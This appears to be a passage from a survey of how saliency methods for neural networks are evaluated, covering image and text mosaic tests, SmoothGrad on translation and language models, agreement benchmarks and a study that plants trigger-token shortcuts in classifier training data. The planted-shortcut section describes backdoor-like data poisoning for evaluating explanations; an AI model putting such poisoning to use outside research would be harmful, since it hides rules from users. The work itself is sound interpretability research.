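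### Mosaics of photographs

A mosaic test needs no retraining because it leaves every photograph intact. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and made a map for the target class. The Focus score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the two target photographs. A map with randomly spread values scores 0.5. Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 on a VGG16 trained to tell cats from dogs and 0.49 on a copy with random weights, so the score depends on what the network has learned.

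They tested six methods on three convolutional networks and four datasets. These are the average scores for ResNet-18:

| Method | Cats and dogs | Museum artworks | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, Grad-CAM scored between 0.79 and 0.97 and came first in eight. SmoothGrad scored between 0.50 and 0.58. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. It came first in three combinations but was less reliable on less accurate networks.

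SmoothGrad's maps can score low without being random, because the gradient measures sensitivity and the "cat" score is also sensitive to the dogs in the mosaic. Changing a dog can raise or lower it. If the gradients are 3 and −3 on both the cats and the dogs, the mosaic score is exactly 0.5, because it counts only positive values. Grad-CAM discards negative values only after adding up its feature maps, so a region that counts as evidence against the class tends to drop out. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage also comes from using a deep layer, as the similar four-photograph test by Rao and colleagues showed.

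Unlike in the mosaic test, discarding the sign helps in the retraining test, because retraining measures only whether a pixel carries information about the class. In a mosaic, all the photographs carry information, and the map must show which class that information supports.

A mosaic score can fall even when the map is faithful. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's score for "peacock" was only 0.49, and some of the map fell on an iguana's head. A round scale on the iguana's jowl resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, so the network may well have used it. Arias-Duart and colleagues treat such cases as a way to find faults in the network. Focus works as a test of maps only if evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class than in photographs of other classes.

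### Mosaics of sentences

Text mosaics are older than Focus. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from different documents, joined ten at a time and let a network classify the result. A method scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from a document of the predicted class. On posts from 20 discussion groups, the hit rates for the gradient of the class score were:

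| Network | Random word | Length of the gradient vector | Dot product of gradient and embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| GRU (a simpler recurrent network) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Poerner and colleagues attribute the weak results for gradient length to its lack of a sign, which fits the photograph mosaic results. The choice of network affected the results about as much as the choice of score. On the LSTM, gradient length was barely better than picking a random word, and Integrated Gradients hardly improved on the dot product (0.60), while an LRP variant adapted to recurrent networks reached 0.79.

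*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) adapted Focus to text. It used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for three tasks: the sentiment of short film-review excerpts, the sentiment of full film reviews, and the emotion of English tweets. Each mosaic had four texts, or two for full reviews, and half of them belonged to the target class. The mosaics included only texts that the model classified correctly when given each one alone.

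TextFocus counts negative scores as well as positive ones. It is the share of all the scores, by size, that have the right sign for their sentence, meaning positive in the target class and negative elsewhere, after an adjustment for sentence length. Chance is again about 0.5. The two methods that beat it were Integrated Gradients and LIME, which deletes random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output:

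| Method | Review excerpts | Full reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The plain gradient, gradient × input, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its value on a baseline input) all scored about 0.5. This is unsurprising for the plain gradient, because Mariotti and colleagues averaged the entries of each word's gradient vector, turning (3, −4) into −0.5. That average is the effect of raising every entry of the embedding equally, which has little to do with what the word contributes.

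The gradient × input result is harder to explain, since the dot product did well in the earlier sentence mosaics. But those tests used recurrent and convolutional networks and checked only the top-ranked word. A map can get its top word right and still be mostly noise elsewhere, which TextFocus would penalise.

Gradient SHAP is the method in the comparison most similar to SmoothGrad. It adds noise to the input, picks random points between a baseline and the noisy input, and averages the gradients at those points before multiplying by the difference from the baseline. Without the noise it would approach Integrated Gradients, which scored far higher. The noise and the random sampling are both possible causes of the gap, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

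### Which results are comparable

Each image study shares only two methods with the text study that followed it:

| Test | Images only | Both | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad | plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | attention, gradient × input |
| Focus and TextFocus | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SmoothGrad, LRP | Integrated Gradients, LIME | plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP |

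Neither Grad-CAM nor SmoothGrad is in the shared column because the text studies did not test them, so these pairs of studies can't show directly whether the gains of either method carry over.

Integrated Gradients is the only method that all four studies tested, and it did much better on text than on images. On images it did worse than random removal and scored between 0.50 and 0.69 on Focus. On text it beat random masking in 14 of the 16 task-model combinations and did best overall on TextFocus.

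Some of this difference probably comes from when positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the pixels of a cat photograph have scores of 6 and −2 for "cat", and those of a dog photograph have 5 and −7. Focus drops the negative values and gives 6/(6 + 5), or about 0.55. Adding up the scores within each photograph first would give the cat 4 and the dog −2, so all the positive evidence would be on the cat. A word's score is already such a sum, so much of the noise has cancelled before TextFocus takes signs into account.

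## SmoothGrad on models that predict the next word

The retraining and mosaic tests on text did not include SmoothGrad, and on text classifiers Zafar and colleagues found it only one point better than the plain gradient. Most of the evidence that it can help on text comes from models that predict the next word. These models read the start of a text, called the prefix, and score every token in their vocabulary as a possible next token. A saliency map shows how much one candidate word's score depends on each word of the prefix. Translation systems work similarly, except that they also read a sentence in the source language.

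### Adding noise to embeddings

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) adapted SmoothGrad to text in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. They started from each word's one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding table gives the word's embedding. They added noise to the embedding, which lets the noise vary each word in many more ways than adding it to the one-hot vector would. Adding it to the one-hot vector would have been closer to the image method, because the vector's entries resemble pixels.

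The one-hot vector also gives a reason to score words by gradient × input, because by the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the 1 is the dot product of the word's gradient and its embedding. Ding and colleagues ignored the derivatives at the zeros because a 0 only means that some other word is absent, whereas a black pixel can carry information about a picture.

The noisy embeddings do not correspond to any word. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each of an embedding's 512 numbers moves it about 0.15 × √512 ≈ 3.4 in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction rarely leads towards any particular word, so a noisy copy of "good" is usually further from "great", or any other given word, than the original was. Nobody can read a noisy embedding, so it is hard to say how much noise is too much.

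Averaging may help the dot product of gradient and embedding more than it helps other scores. The dot product is often a small difference between large positive and negative parts, so a slight change in the gradient can reverse its sign. For the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a gradient of (3, −4) gives 0, (3.5, −4) gives 0.4 and (2.5, −4) gives −0.4. Averaging over many noisy copies of the input reduces this variation.

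Other text versions of SmoothGrad average a different quantity. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes the length of the word's gradient vector in each noisy copy and then averages the lengths. The fluctuations then stay in the score, as they do with squared SmoothGrad on images. Two text studies can therefore both report "SmoothGrad" but average different things.

### Matching words in translation

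Ding and colleagues tested their method on word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation to the source word it translates, such as "we" to the German "wir". For each translated word, they chose the source word with the highest saliency score. They compared their choices with human annotations for 508 German–English, 447 English–French and 248 Romanian–English sentence pairs. The alignment error rate is 0% when all the choices match the annotations.

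They trained convolutional, LSTM and transformer translators, and made each one produce the reference translation so that the annotations would apply. Each map used 30 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.15, which they had settled on using 30 German–English sentences and the transformer. The error rates for German to English, in per cent, were:

| Score for each source word | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
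|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute gradient with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |

SmoothGrad lowered the error of gradient × input on every network, in both directions of every language pair. On the convolutional network, the smoothed error was slightly lower than that of fast-align, a dedicated alignment tool (28.4%). In a control, averaging the attention weights over the same kind of noisy copies usually raised the error, so noise alone does not produce better alignments.

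The transformer gained most because its plain gradient × input did so badly, 24 points worse than its attention weights. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the transformer being so non-linear almost everywhere that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

The noise level mattered a good deal. On one German–English sentence, the transformer's map was still unreliable at a noise level of 0.05 and almost random at 0.3. The maps also spread over more words as the noise increased. The entropy of the transformer's alignment scores, which measures this spread, rose from 1.91 without noise to 2.76 at a noise level of 0.15. SmoothGrad on text thus improved the choice of the top word but did not make the map sharper.

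One possible reason comes from work on weather forecasting. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) argues that when noise is added to the input, attention layers shift where the high scores fall as well as changing their size. Averaging the shifted maps would blur the peaks. Nobody seems to have tested this on text.

Alignment tests plausibility. A translation model may well use a neighbouring word to choose the right verb ending, but a saliency map that highlights that word would count as an error under the annotations. Ding and colleagues themselves advised against using alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggested tasks with a clearer answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

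### Agreement in number and gender

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, built such a benchmark by extending the agreement test of Poerner and colleagues. For example, a model predicts "are" after the prefix "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". The plural "companies" is a cue, a noun that agrees with the correct verb. The singular "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors, nouns that would favour "is". A map passes if a cue scores higher than every attractor. If the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, the map passes only if an attractor scores higher than every cue, because the map should explain the model's prediction even when it is wrong.

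There were four test sets:

- **Penn Treebank:** 1,448 natural sentences, testing the number of a verb.
- **Syneval:** 6,280 sentences made from templates, also testing the number of a verb.
- **CoNLL:** 586 extracts from longer documents, testing the gender of a pronoun.
- **Winobias:** 1,000 template sentences, also testing the gender of a pronoun.

A saliency map for the next word itself would mix grammatical agreement with other influences on the prediction. After "At the polling station people", a model might predict "vote" partly because "people" is plural and partly because of the polling station. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with a probe, a new linear layer that predicts only number (singular or plural) or gender (masculine or feminine). They trained only the probe, then made saliency maps for its predictions.

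They compared three language models trained on Wikipedia text: an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a QRNN (a recurrent network that uses convolutions) with 154 million, and a 16-layer transformer with 247 million. SmoothGrad used 30 noisy copies, with the noise variance set to 0.15 times the L2 norm of the embedding table. All three methods scored each word by gradient × input. These are the shares of cases that passed:

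| Network | Method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
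| Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

SmoothGrad was the best method on the transformer throughout and beat the plain gradient in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the QRNN on CoNLL, where the plain gradient's reported score was 0.669 and SmoothGrad's was 0.503. The 0.669 must be a mistake, because it combines the rates for correct predictions (0.638) and wrong ones (0.546) but is higher than both. The right figure would be about 0.61, which is still above SmoothGrad's. So Ding and Koehn's statement that SmoothGrad consistently beat the plain gradient is slightly too strong.

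These gains are measured against a very weak baseline, the plain gradient. Random scores would pass about 54% of the transformer's Penn Treebank cases, so the plain gradient's 0.551 is no better than chance. On the LSTM, it did worse than chance on all four sets.

The gains also depend on the word score. When Ding and Koehn used the length of the gradient vector instead of the dot product, SmoothGrad lowered the pass rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. For example, the rate fell from 0.604 to 0.592 for the transformer on Penn Treebank. Ding and Koehn suggest this is because length has no sign, as Poerner and colleagues did with the sentence mosaics. With SmoothGrad and gradient length, the LSTM's maps on Syneval passed 27% of cases when the prediction was correct and 96% when it was wrong. Always picking the nearest noun would pass 14% and 86%, so these maps were probably marking recent nouns whatever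 the model predicted. With the dot product, the pass rate was 95% whether the prediction was correct or wrong.

In the 2019 study, SmoothGrad cut the transformer's alignment error with the mean absolute gradient from 51.1% to 36.4%. Ding and Koehn say the study also found no benefit from SmoothGrad for unsigned scores, which is true of its convolutional translator but not its transformer. An unsigned score can still find the right source word in alignment because, unlike in the agreement test, most source words are irrelevant to a given output word.

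The transformer's lead over the recurrent networks was largest on CoNLL, where the prefix can be several hundred words long. Ding and Koehn suspect that the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the recurrent networks' many steps.

### Consistency and what it measures

Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness by making changes that should not affect the model's reasoning and checking whether the map stayed the same. In one test, they swapped nouns for others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" for "woman". In the other, they compared the model's map with that of a distilled copy, a smaller model trained to imitate the original's outputs. Both tests use the Pearson correlation between the two maps, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

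These are the correlations with the distilled copy when the model's prediction was correct (on Winobias, where neither gender is correct, when it was feminine), with the plain gradient first and SmoothGrad second:

| Network | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.325 → 0.242 | 0.370 → 0.453 | 0.301 → 0.190 | 0.082 → 0.071 |
| QRNN | 0.208 → 0.043 | 0.228 → 0.144 | 0.147 → 0.010 | 0.212 → 0.063 |
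| Transformer | 0.160 → 0.584 | 0.219 → 0.598 | 0.289 → 0.688 | 0.104 → 0.656 |

SmoothGrad greatly helped the transformer, hurt the QRNN and had mixed effects on the LSTM. Swapping nouns gave the same pattern. On Syneval, SmoothGrad raised the transformer's correlation from 0.367 to 0.604 but lowered the QRNN's from 0.226 to 0.166. Integrated Gradients was usually the most consistent method on the recurrent networks.

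Ding and Koehn contrast this with images, where Yeh and colleagues had found that both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients made maps more consistent. But the image study changed the input only slightly, and almost any average over noisy copies will stay consistent under such small changes. Swapping a noun moves its embedding much further. Because the tests differ, the contrast does not show that images and text behave differently.

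Consistency is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A map that scored each word by its distance from the end of the prefix would be identical for a model and any distilled copy, because it depends on neither. That map would fail the plausibility test, but a less obvious one could pass every test. As the noise gets wider, the smoothed gradient depends less on the sentence. Suppose it became one fixed direction in embedding space, pointing from singular nouns to plural ones. The map for a plural verb would then give every plural noun a high score and every singular noun a low one.

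Such a map would put cues above attractors whether or not the model's prediction was correct. It would barely change if one plural noun were swapped for another, and a copy of the model that had learned the same distinction would produce much the same map. It could not show which of three plural nouns in a sentence the model had used. The benchmark cannot rule out that SmoothGrad's success on the transformer comes partly from maps like this. Removing individual nouns and recording how the prediction changed would help settle the question, but Ding and Koehn did not do this.

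In one of Ding and Koehn's examples, the distilled transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after a prefix beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". All three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", which is singular but not the subject. Ding and Koehn take this as a sign that a language model can make the right prediction from the wrong noun, but a saliency map that gave high scores to any singular noun would also highlight "recovery".

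Low consistency is also hard to interpret because a model and its copy may reach similar outputs in different ways, like the pairs of classifiers that Zafar and colleagues compared. The transformer's copy had 4 layers instead of 16 and was noticeably worse at predicting text.

Removing one of the QRNN's four layers, though, made its maps much better, raising the pass rate of Integrated Gradients on Syneval from 0.797 to 0.981. At least some of the QRNN's inconsistency therefore came from poor maps of the original model. Ding and Koehn also trained smaller transformers of various shapes and found that the better method changed with depth and test set, with no clear pattern. They recommend testing a saliency method on the exact model that someone wants to explain.

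### Newer language models

Researchers still use SmoothGrad on language models but rarely test it directly. For example, *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) compares the words that five language models use to predict the next word with the words that matter for predicting a reader's brain activity. Its main results use Integrated Gradients, and it also reports results for SmoothGrad and gradient × input, but it does not test which of the three methods is best. No one appears to have repeated Ding and Koehn's benchmark with SmoothGrad on a current model.

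*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the agreement benchmark, with 29,000 natural examples of subject–verb agreement. It excludes SmoothGrad, partly because each noisy copy needs its own backward pass, and partly because users have no way to choose the noise level when they don't know the correct map. The second objection is serious, since Ding and colleagues tuned their noise on annotated sentences. A removal test could guide the choice without annotations, but the test's faults would then affect the result.

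They counted how often one of a map's top two tokens belonged to the verb's subject. On the smallest GPT-2 model, this happened 26% of the time with gradient × input and 28% with random scores. On a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 24%. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with special rules for attention, reached 88% on the same Llama model. Gradient × input is therefore about as weak on these models as on Ding and Koehn's. It is unknown whether averaging would improve it.

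One test on a larger model gave SmoothGrad a very poor result. Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, replaced the tokens of a text with a baseline value, once starting from the highest-ranked token and once from the lowest-ranked. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so a random ranking scores about zero. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

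| Map | Next word on Wikipedia | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 |

On next-word prediction, SmoothGrad scored well below zero even after a search for the best noise level, meaning that replacing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than replacing those it ranked highest. But the comparison with gradient × input changed two things at once, because the researchers' SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 20 noisy copies and does not multiply by the input. Ding and Koehn had seen gains only with that multiplication. SmoothGrad also scored at chance on an image transformer (−0.04), where gradient × input scored 0.80, so the failure was not specific to text. The experiment is good evidence against this version of SmoothGrad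 but little evidence about the version that worked for Ding and Koehn in 2021.

Achtibat and colleagues also noticed that their AttnLRP maps for language models had no visible speckle, unlike those for image transformers, and suggested that the discrete nature of text might explain it. But Arras and colleagues describe the plain gradient maps of a Llama model as very noisy, and Ding and colleagues had said the same of their transformer translator. SmoothGrad may therefore still have noise to remove on text, and the AttnLRP maps are probably clean because of the method's rules for passing scores back through the network.

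The most favourable recent evidence is indirect. *GrAInS* uses saliency to change a language model's behaviour. The method finds the few tokens that most favour a good answer over a bad one, and those that do the opposite. It masks each group, records how the model's internal activations change, and then adds a correction based on those changes while the model writes. The researchers tried several ways of choosing the tokens on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text:

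| How the tokens were chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 50.08 |
| At random | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.75 |

SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on all three tests, by 2.0 to 3.4 points, and slightly beat Integrated Gradients on one of them. The gain plausibly came from choosing better tokens. But even random tokens raised accuracy by nearly 3 points, so much of the benefit of a correction can come from something other than the choice of tokens. Tokens that steer a model well also do not necessarily explain accurately how it reached its original answer.

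## Planted shortcuts in text classifiers and the choice of word score

Tests based on grammar or word alignment compare a saliency map with the words that should matter, but a model may rely on different ones. To avoid this problem, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers on texts in which made-up tokens determined the label. After confirming that the models had learned this rule, they knew which tokens the models relied on and could check whether each saliency method ranked them first.

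Real classifiers learn similar rules, which researchers call shortcuts. Some sentiment classifiers largely ignore a film review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and some toxicity detectors react too strongly to words for identity groups. Developers would like a map to expose these shortcuts, but the methods can disagree completely. In one review sentence, "eastwood" was BERT's most important token when scored by the length of its gradient vector and its least important when scored by gradient × input. A developer could not tell from these maps whether the model was judging films by the names in them.

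### How the planting works

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut, using tokens that did not occur in the original texts:

- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

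Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of the ordered pair in a short summary of the work under the same title. With the tokens "zeroa" and "onea", "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original positive label because one token alone has no effect. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers added single tokens to some of the ordinary training texts so that the models would have to learn the full rule.

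They planted each of three shortcuts in three datasets, which made nine combinations. The first dataset contained sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens; the second contained full film reviews, about ten times as long; and the third contained Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger. For each combination they trained BERT, which has 109 million parameters, and an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and has about 5 million.

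The models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, they were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for models trained only on the original data, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Their accuracy on the original test sets fell by 0.6 points or less on average.

For the two-token shortcuts, the checks could not detect a model that had learned to use only one token, because neither test set contained texts with only one of the two. A map that marked only that token would be faithful to such a model but receive only half credit. The training data did include texts with a lone token, which makes this unlikely but still possible.

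The main measure is precision at k, the share of the map's k highest-ranked tokens that are planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If the top two tokens for an ordered pair are "zeroa", which is planted, and "charming", which is not, the precision is 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also recorded how far down the ranking one must go to find every planted token.

### What the methods found

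These are the precision scores for the main methods. Each cell lists the scores for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order.

| Model and method | Review sentences | Full reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
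| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients (mask baseline) | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient (mean) | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
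| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

Random scores reached at most 0.10. On BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine datasets, clearly better than methods that use hundreds or thousands of times as much computation. On the LSTM, it scored about 0.5 on the six datasets with two-token shortcuts, so it typically found one planted token and missed the other. Gradient × input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but did badly throughout on BERT.

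Results on the simplest shortcut poorly predicted results on the others. For the LSTM on full reviews, gradient × input scored 1.00 on the single-token shortcut but only 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut.

Settings also mattered for some methods. Using the gradient's L1 norm instead of its L2 norm made no difference on BERT and little on the LSTM, and differentiating the probability instead of the class score didn't change the results for either norm. Integrated Gradients was much more sensitive. For a single token in review sentences, its score on BERT was 0.29 with an all-zero baseline, 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.79 with the padding token. For the ordered pair in the same sentences, the padding token gave only 0.14. Switching from the class score to the probability lowered the mask-token result from 0.71 to 0.48. LIME improved with more perturbed copies of the text,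 and its results depended on which token replaced the hidden words.

These numbers come from one training run per model. Zafar and colleagues found that retraining with a new random start can change a text map considerably, so small differences in the table may not be reliable. The gap between 0.99 and 0.41 is much too large for this to matter.

### One gradient, three scores

The norm, the mean and gradient × input all start from the same gradient vector. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and a network gives these gradients to a planted token and to the ordinary word "film":

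| | Planted token | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Embedding | (1, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Mean of the gradient | 0 | 1 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Gradient × input (dot product) | 1 | 0.5 |

The norm and the dot product rank the planted token first, but the mean ranks "film" first. If the planted token's embedding were (1, 1, 1), its dot product would be 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and "film" would come first by that score too, even though the gradient and its norm would be the same. A precision score for "the gradient" therefore depends on both the gradient and the method used to turn it into a single number.

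On BERT, changing only this last step moved the precision from 0.99 to about 0.4. The mean scored between 0.34 and 0.46 on all nine datasets, whether the gradient was of the class score or the probability. If the planted token has by far the longest gradient, its mean will usually be far from zero, but it may be positive or negative, so the token will rank either first or last. In review sentences of about 21 tokens, ranking first 41% of the time and last otherwise would give an average rank of about 13. The actual average was 12, no better than a random ranking. In most texts, the planted token probably did get an extreme score, but a negative one that ranked it last.

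Another group found only 12% to 13% of the single-token shortcuts it had planted in review sentences, which Bastings and colleagues blame on its use of the mean. The mean can be only part of the reason, since it reached 0.41 for the same kind of shortcut in Bastings and colleagues' own experiment.

The reason gradient × input fails on BERT is less obvious. Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline gave the same nine precision scores as gradient × input, to two decimal places, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. This would happen if BERT's output hardly changed when all the embeddings shrank towards zero together. The gradients along the path would then differ in length but not in direction, so averaging them would barely change the word ranking.

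BERT's design could well have this effect, because it rescales each embedding to a standard size before the first layer. The dot product of a gradient and an embedding estimates how the output changes when the embedding gets slightly longer or shorter, and BERT largely cancels that change. If so, gradient × input measures BERT's sensitivity only along a direction where it has very little, while the gradient norm measures its sensitivity in all directions. Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation.

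The dot product can also put a planted token at the bottom of the ranking. For the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews, a reader had to go down to place 212 on average in the LSTM's gradient × input ranking to find both planted tokens, compared with 161 in a random ranking. The method must often have given one of them a strongly negative score, as if it were evidence against the predicted label. Scoring by the norm avoids this problem because a norm is never negative.

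### Do residual connections explain BERT's advantage?

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm works better on BERT partly because BERT's residual connections make the gradient less noisy. This fits the theory of shattered gradients, in which residual connections slow the breakdown of gradients with depth. The LSTM has only one layer in each direction, so it has no residual connections between layers.

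The suggestion doesn't fit well with the paper's own results. Gradient × input uses the same LSTM gradients as the norm, so noisy gradients should have hurt both scores, yet gradient × input found every single-token shortcut and most of the ordered pairs. Differences between the two models in depth, size, use of attention and pretraining could also matter. BERT was extensively pretrained, whereas the LSTM started with only pretrained word embeddings.

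Results on other transformers count against residual connections as a sufficient explanation. Arras and colleagues, whose agreement benchmark includes both scores, checked whether one of the map's top two tokens belonged to the verb's subject. They tried two kinds of norm and reported the better one:

| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 78% | 29% | 8% |
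| BERT large | 56% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 59% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 58% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 28% | 37% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 28% | 38% | 24% |

All six models have residual connections, but the norm is excellent on BERT, fairly good on GPT-2 and barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the families differ so much. *ICE* (2026) gives examples from a larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama model where gradient maps for film-review sentences highlight function words at the beginning and miss the words that carry the sentiment.

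### Why next-word prediction can give the opposite answer

Ding and Koehn left the norm out of the main results of their agreement benchmark because it had performed much worse than the dot product in a preliminary study. In their appendix, the norm with the plain gradient passed more cases than the dot product in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all four on the LSTM, but it did worse in three of the four on the transformer. With SmoothGrad, the norm did worse in all 12, often by a wide margin. For example, on pronoun gender in long documents, the transformer's smoothed maps passed 96% of cases with the dot product and 53% with the norm.

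Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests count as correct. In Ding and Koehn's test, a map must separate nouns that favour the predicted verb form from nouns that favour the other one, which requires a signed score. Planted-shortcut tests have no such competing group of words. They count every planted token as correct, whatever the sign of its effect, and most other words have little influence.

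The benchmark of Arras and colleagues also uses next-word prediction, but its maps have to pick out the subject from all the words in the sentence, most of which barely affect the verb's form. This may be why the norm did well there on GPT-2.

Signs and tasks do not explain all the differences in results. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, also looked for the word that settles a grammatical choice, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and a similar model called GPT-Neo. The norm ranked that word lower than did gradient × input or a method that blanks out each word in turn. Yin and Neubig left the norm out of their study with human readers because of this result and because it gives no direction. Arras and colleagues got the opposite result on a GPT-2 of the same size. The type of sentence may explain the difference, since Yin and Neubig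 used short template sentences such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves", while Arras and colleagues used natural text.

A model's training can matter as well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned one on each classification task, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions. They masked a map's top-ranked tokens, 10% at a time, and had another language model fill the gaps with text meant to change the classifier's answer. A good map needs fewer changes. They stopped at 50%, and these are the average shares of tokens masked, in per cent:

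| Ranking | Fine-tuned, review sentences | Fine-tuned, full reviews | General, review sentences | General, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 33.4 | 31.0 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
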